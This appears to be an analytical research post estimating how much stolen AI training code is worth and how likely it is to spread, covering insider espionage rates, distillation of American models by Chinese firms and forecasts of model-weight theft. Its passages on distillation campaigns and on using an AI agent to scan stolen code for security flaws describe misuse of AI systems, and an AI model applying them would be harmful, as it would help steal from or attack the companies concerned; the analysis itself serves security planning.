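| Recipient | Gets the code immediately | Gets it after 3 months | Gets it after 6 months |
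|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months behind, needs 4 months | 1.5 | 1.2 | No gain |
| 9 months behind, needs 1 month with AI agents | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 24 months behind, needs 4 months | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 24 months behind, needs 12 months | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

A recipient that is far behind appears to gain most, but only if it can use the code. In East Germany, the industries furthest behind gained little. A recipient two years behind may also lack the necessary chips. A gain of a factor of 1.5 is also small compared with the growth in hardware. If leading companies increase their training compute fivefold a year, they gain as much from that growth in about three months.

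The 5-month gain lasts only if the recipient keeps improving the stolen methods. If it only follows what other companies publish and release, it would have reached the same point anyway 9 months after the copying. The theft would then put it further ahead than it would otherwise have been only from month 4 to month 9, by a little less each month.

The halving time is also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an estimate of 8.4 months for 2012 to 2023, based on 231 language models, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that interval, a 5-month gain is worth a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. The same paper cites an estimate of 9 months for programs that classify images, with a wider interval of 4 to 25 months.

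Individual recipients may differ widely from the average. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that better methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency improvement over ten years at a factor of 22,000, but the paper finds that for very small runs it could be only 20. At that rate, the computing power needed for a given result would halve about every 28 months, so 5 months of progress would improve efficiency by only about 13% for someone with little computing power.

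The paper also found that progress comes in jumps. At 2023 levels of computing power, switching from an older design to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale. A stolen codebase could stay valuable for years if it dates from just after such a jump, or lose most of its value in a few months if it dates from just before one.

### What the 2026 figures add

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, provides more recent evidence. It reports the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later refinement. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. The decline accelerated steeply in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

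This does not show whether the 8-month halving time has become shorter, because loss also falls when a company trains a larger model with more chips using the same methods. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi also mentions possible measurement problems, including a concern that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, which can affect the score, and that the test data are limited.

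The figures still suggest that different parts of a codebase age at different speeds. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from refining models after pretraining. Someone who stole its pretraining code in 2023 might have found it surprisingly current two years later, although OpenAI may have found cheaper ways to reach the same result. Code from just before the improvements of 2026 would have aged much faster. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI could produce many more advances in pretraining as early as 2027, which would make today's methods outdated even sooner.

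The 9-month lag in the example is an assumption, but a plausible one. The best models with freely available weights are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best public American models. Their developers may be further behind the code inside American companies, which have stronger unreleased models. The same lag is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be, because the best models are improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change around April 2024.

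### Other ways to catch up

The value of stolen code also depends on what the recipient could have obtained without it. The table compares theft with the main alternatives.

| Method | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a codebase | Detailed methods, settings and perhaps a record of failures | Chips, most data and the builders' skill |
| Hiring a competitor's engineers | Skill and general knowledge | The code, and whatever the engineers did not work on |
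| Reading publications | Ideas that anyone may use | Recent secrets and many practical details |
| Discovering methods independently | Methods that fit the recipient's own system | The time lost on ideas that fail |
| Training on a competitor's outputs | A model that imitates some of the competitor's abilities | The methods needed to build a better one |

For an American AI company, hiring engineers is usually better than using stolen code. Engineers bring the tacit knowledge that stolen files lack, and they can lawfully use their general skills. American industrial spies in Britain were already looking for skilled workers as well as machines in the early years of the United States, according to a history cited by Glitz and Meyersson. But one recruit knows only part of a large system, so a company may have to hire several people from the same team.

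Public research can also progress quickly. The NanoGPT volunteers share their improvements, and anyone can start from the latest version. Their results come from a very small model, and some may not work on a large one. Still, a recipient that waits a few months may get a good substitute for a stolen method without legal risk.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had signs DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute at least part of DeepSeek's success to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models. A company that wants a good chatbot soon may prefer distillation to a stolen codebase, because it can start without understanding how the competitor trained the stronger model. But the competitor can block the company's accounts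 or hide the model's reasoning.

Glitz and Meyersson found that East German espionage was about equally useful in industries with more and with less access to imports. Stolen information may have substituted for foreign products in some industries and helped engineers make better use of them in others. The study therefore gives only limited support to the idea that states that cannot attract foreign engineers or buy advanced technology have the most to gain from theft.

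### Few users, but more possible holders

Perhaps only a few dozen organisations have enough chips and experienced staff to use a leading company's pretraining code at anything like its intended scale. But a small team can take a free model and apply many of the company's methods for refining finished models at modest cost. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. A thief might therefore find more buyers for the refinement code than for the pretraining code.

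Some uses require hardly any chips. For example, a hacker could have an AI agent search the code for security flaws in the company's systems. A flaw stays useful until the company fixes it, even if the training methods in the same code are outdated.

People who cannot use the code can still keep it or try to sell it. Storing it costs almost nothing, but it loses value over time. In the example, a buyer 9 months behind gains nothing from code that arrives more than 5 months after the theft, so a thief who spends half a year looking for a buyer has lost the most capable ones. The remaining buyers are further behind and less likely to have the chips to use it. They may also be unable to tell whether the code would work for them, which probably helped keep the asking price for Mistral's repositories at $25,000.

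Holders may also guard an outdated copy less closely, as may have happened with the iPhone hacking toolkit Coruna. The code could then spread to more holders even though none of the new ones trains a model with it.

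## Estimating the chance that stolen code spreads

Suppose an engineer has left an AI company with a copy of its training code. Whether the code will spread and whether a foreign state will get it are separate questions. Rough numbers help keep them separate and show which guesses affect the results. Nobody has the data to calculate these chances properly, so every input below is illustrative unless it comes with a source.

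### One insider with the code

The first recipient of the stolen code might be a new employer, a state, or a criminal seller or broker. For each, the chance of onward transfer is the chance that it gets the code multiplied by the chance that it then passes the code on.

| First recipient | Chance it gets the code | Chance it then passes it on | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New employer | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
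| State | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Criminal seller or broker | 2% | 70% | 1.4% |

If the routes are independent, the chance that the code goes beyond its first recipient through at least one of them is 1 − (0.985 × 0.990 × 0.986), or about 4%. In this example, that is slightly lower than the 5% chance that a state gets the code from the insider. The most likely outcome, at about 65%, is that nobody gets the code from the insider.

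The routes are not independent, because an engineer with a good new job has less reason to approach a broker. But the total would still be about 4% even if each route ruled out the other two.

The inputs fit the evidence only loosely. Most thieves in the Carnegie Mellon cases were heading for a competitor or their own business, but some people never hand over what they took and some employers would refuse it, so 30% seems reasonable. The resale model implies a low chance that an employer passes the code on and a high chance that a criminal does. The framework from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues does not provide better numbers because it leaves open how likely an attack is.

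A state could also get the code second-hand. If every broker transfer in the example went to a state, the chance of a state getting the code would rise from 5% to 6.3%.

The table leaves out public release. A 1% chance that the insider posts the code online, or loses it to someone who does, would raise the chance of spread only from 3.9% to 4.8%. But it would raise the expected number of holders much more. If a public release creates 1,000 holders, a 1% chance of release adds ten holders on average, while the 30% chance of reaching an employer adds 0.3.

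### Which guess matters most

Doubling either of the employer figures adds about 1.5 percentage points to the estimate, more than doubling any other input does. But some inputs are much more uncertain than others, so the next table shows the estimate with one input at a time set to a low and a high value, both reasonably defensible.

| Input | Low and high value | Resulting chance of onward transfer |
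|---|---|---|
| Employer gets the code | 10% to 60% | 2.9% to 5.3% |
| Employer passes it on | 1% to 20% | 2.7% to 8.2% |
| State gets the code | 0.5% to 20% | 3.0% to 6.8% |
| State passes it on | 5% to 80% | 3.1% to 6.8% |
| Broker gets the code | 0.5% to 10% | 2.8% to 9.3% |
| Broker passes it on | 40% to 95% | 3.3% to 4.3% |

The estimate depends most on the chance that a broker gets the code, followed by the chance that an employer passes it on. Very few of the thieves in the Carnegie Mellon data stole in order to sell, so the high value for the broker is probably too high for an ordinary departing engineer. It would be more realistic for someone already looking for a buyer. There is less evidence about what employers do with stolen code.

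The chance that a state passes the code on depends partly on whether we count an intelligence service and the laboratory it steals for as one holder or two. The example counts them as one and uses 20%. If we count them separately, 80% is more realistic, and the overall chance of onward transfer rises to 6.8%.

The chance of onward transfer is 0.3% with all six inputs at their low values and 33% with all six at their high values. Quoting the 4% estimate without this range makes it sound far more precise than it is. The chance that a state gets the code directly depends on only one input, which ranges from 0.5% to 20%.

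### One departure and five hundred

These figures all assume that the insider has taken code, which most people who leave have not done. Suppose that 500 people with access to sensitive code leave AI companies each year, and that each has a 0.1% chance of committing espionage. The chance that none of them does is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one case is about 39% in a single year and 92% over five years.

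The colleague who resigned last week is still very probably innocent. The chance that any particular one of the year's 500 leavers was a spy would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.25%, even with proof that at least one of them was.

The 39% figure holds only if the cases are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that a state is running a campaign to recruit people who leave. Each person who leaves then has a 1% chance of spying if the campaign exists, and no chance otherwise. The average chance per person is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one case in a year falls to about 10%, and if there is one case, there are probably several.

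*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of extremely fast AI progress, used a higher rate for people who still work at a company. It assumed that about 0.5% of employees with access to the most useful secrets at the leading American company were leaking them to China, willingly or under pressure, and that this would rise to 1% in 2026. At the 0.5% rate, a company with 1,000 such employees has a 99% chance of having at least one spy. That rate roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project.

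One wartime project is weak evidence for a rate. The Manhattan Project tried to keep its work secret from the Soviet Union, an ally with committed sympathisers in the United States. It is unclear whether China has comparable support inside AI companies, but these companies employ many people from abroad and vet them less than a weapons programme would.

Dean also reports a poll of ten participants in a session on AI security. They gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government selected the group to avoid this. If the chances are independent, this implies a rate of about 0.36% per person. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said he is "90% sure" China has spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Among 2,000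 employees, an even lower rate of 0.12% per person is enough to make at least one spy 90% likely.

### What a silent year proves

If a year passes and nobody reports that the code has spread, this is some evidence that it has not. The evidence is stronger if we would probably have heard about a spread.

Imagine 1,000 insiders who have each taken code. In 100 of these cases the code has spread, and in 40 of those 100 the public learns of it within a year. In the remaining 960 cases the public hears nothing that year, but the code has spread in 60 of them. A year without public news therefore lowers the estimated chance of spread from 10% to about 6%.

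A second silent year could lower the chance of spread to under 4%, but only if the remaining cases are as likely to become public as the earlier ones were. They probably aren't, because the most visible cases become public first. If half of the 100 cases have an 80% chance of becoming public each year and the other half never become public, the first silent year still lowers the chance of spread to about 6%. The second lowers it only to 5.5%, and further silent years can't bring it below 5.3%.

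The table shows how much this varies by kind of spread. In each row, the chance that that kind of spread has happened is 10% before the silent year.

| Kind of spread | What might reveal it | Chance that it becomes public within a year | Chance that it has happened, after a silent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posting | Anyone can find the files | 95% | 0.6% |
| Offer on a criminal forum | Journalists and security companies read the forums | 80% | 2.2% |
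| Use by a new employer | A lawsuit, or an employee who talks | 20% | 8.2% |
| Private use by a state | A defector, or a spy who gets caught | 3% | 9.7% |

Past cases support the order of the rows, though not the exact figures. The public noticed the leaked source code of Claude Code within hours, and *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, has the same date as the leak. But Peter Williams sold his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker for about three years before the public knew. An observer who took the lack of public reports as evidence that the tools had not spread would have become more confident each year, and been wrong.

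If a Chinese model suddenly matches an American one, distillation is a much better documented explanation than theft. In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six Chinese companies had used it to copy abilities from American models. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

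Companies can detect distillation of their models because every request goes through their own systems. The advisory lists signs such as accounts that are active around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. A laboratory that reads stolen code on its own computers sends the victim nothing to detect. We should therefore expect to know far more about distillation than about stolen code, even if both were equally common.

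### Which thefts become known

A theft usually enters the public record only if the company notices it, someone discloses it, and a prosecutor or the company goes to court. Suppose companies notice half of all thefts and report 40% of those, and prosecutors bring charges in half of the reported cases. The public would then learn of one theft in ten.

We cannot simply multiply the known cases by ten, because some kinds of theft are much more likely to become known than others. Imagine 100 thefts, of which 90 benefit new employers and 10 benefit states, so the true state share is 10%. If 20% of the employer cases become known but only 2% of the state cases do, because intelligence services are careful, states will account for about 1% of the known cases. If 5% of the employer cases and 30% of the state cases become known, because prosecutors give priority to foreign espionage, states will account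 for 40%.

Basu Choudhary and Searle (2017), in *Modelling a firm's decision to report a theft of trade secrets*, review why a company might not report a theft. It may not have noticed the theft or may not know who did it. It may be embarrassed, want to stay on good terms with a business partner, or fear that a court case will reveal more of the secret. In one survey they cite, 48% of respondents gave negative publicity as a reason for not reporting a computer security breach to the police. They also cite research showing that a company's share price falls when it announces a theft of trade secrets, although studies of security breaches in general have had mixed results.

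Their own model is a game between a company and a government agency. The company, which may have strong or weak security, decides whether to report a theft, and the agency decides how much priority to give the case. They note that the FBI asks companies for details of a stolen secret's value and how they protected it, which suggests that it prefers well-protected, valuable secrets. If so, the record will underrepresent thefts from careless companies, even though those companies are probably the easiest to steal from.

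Most prosecuted cases come from industries other than AI. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, published a review of Economic Espionage Act cases in which 64.6% of the victims were manufacturers and most had more than 1,000 employees. Large companies have more secrets worth stealing, but they also have more lawyers and better logs, so they are more likely to notice a theft and pursue it. Thefts from small companies may therefore be undercounted, which may matter for AI companies, since several grew from small start-ups in a few years.

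Other pressures make theft look larger than it is. A company seeking an injunction, as xAI was in its suit against Xuechen Li, has reason to describe its files as priceless. Prosecutors may announce a case in stronger terms than they can later support, as they did with the espionage charges against Linwei Ding. Security companies also sell more when customers are afraid.

National totals are even less reliable. An American commission put the country's annual losses from trade-secret theft at between $180 billion and $540 billion. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, traces these figures to a 2014 study that relied on guesses about the scale of other crimes, such as drug trafficking and corruption. The paper also points out that a well-known estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime, $375 billion to $575 billion, leaves out people changing jobs, which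 is the most important way that trade secrets leak. The commission's figures may well be much too high, and neither estimate helps us judge the chance that a departing engineer's code will spread.

### Published forecasts and events so far

Forecasters have mostly tried to predict the theft of model weights rather than code. Weights are easier to define, and their theft would be more dramatic. Dean is unusual in also forecasting the security of what the report calls algorithmic secrets. The forecast uses RAND's five security levels. A company at level 3 for weights has a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt to steal them by a criminal syndicate or a hostile insider with up to $1 million to spend. Levels 4 and 5 require it to withstand attempts by states.

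Dean predicted that in December 2026 the leading American company would be at level 3 for weights but only level 2 for secrets. In Dean's definition, the thief needs just 1 kilobyte of the most valuable recent information, about a long paragraph. About 2,000 employees would have access to such information, and 20 of them would be leaking it to China. China would then steal the weights of the best American model in early 2027, and the US government would find out within a month.

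The forecast for weights looks about right so far. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both companies as below it. Either way, neither could count on stopping a determined state. This makes theft more feasible, but it does not show that any has occurred.

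Nobody can check the forecast of 20 compromised employees. No one has publicly confirmed any at a leading AI company, but this is strong evidence against the forecast only if spies are likely to be exposed. If each of 20 spies had a 5% chance of public exposure in a year, there would be a 36% chance of hearing about none of them, compared with 1% if each had a 20% chance of exposure.

Dean predicted the theft for next year, but it may come later if the rest of the scenario is running late. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on the measures it could quantify. At that pace, events that the scenario places in early 2027 would happen in early 2028. But the grading covers only 2025, and by some measures progress sped up in 2026. A state's decision to steal also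 depends on more than how good the models are.

Dean cites an earlier poll, from November 2024, in which 21 of 27 people (78%) at an AI security workshop agreed that a state would "most likely" steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. The 78% is the share who agreed, not their estimate of the chance of theft, since someone who thinks the chance is 55% and someone who thinks it is 99% could both agree. The attendees may also be more worried than other experts.

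*AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) forecasts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model from a leading laboratory. It gives no probability, but the annual report's record is a rough guide. Of its 69 graded forecasts since 2018, 33 (48%) came true in full. The chance for this one is probably well below 48% because it is more specific than most. The attack has to be led by AI, obtain all the weights and become public in time for someone to grade the forecast.

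Traders on a prediction market have bet on whether a major AI laboratory would announce a theft of its weights before 2027. Mantic, a website that mirrors the market, includes a comment from a trader who bet against such an announcement when the price implied a chance of about 54%. The trader pointed out that someone would have to steal weights, not just code or documents, and that the company would then have to announce the theft, which it has a strong incentive to avoid.

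A simple calculation suggests the trader was right that the price was too high. Dean reports another poll in which ten participants put the chance that the US government would discover a state's theft of weights within a month at 46.9%. Even after a discovery, the company would still have to tell the public. If only half of such thefts were announced before the deadline, a 54% chance of an announcement would require a chance of theft above 100%. By early December, no major laboratory had announced such a theft.

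These forecasts cover attacks on weights or the number of spies across a whole company, not the chance that one departing engineer's code will reach a state or spread. A state that can already copy what it wants through distillation has less reason to risk such attacks or use spies. But the Chinese companies' campaigns show that they are willing to break an American company's rules to catch up, so a state or company offered stolen code might well accept it.
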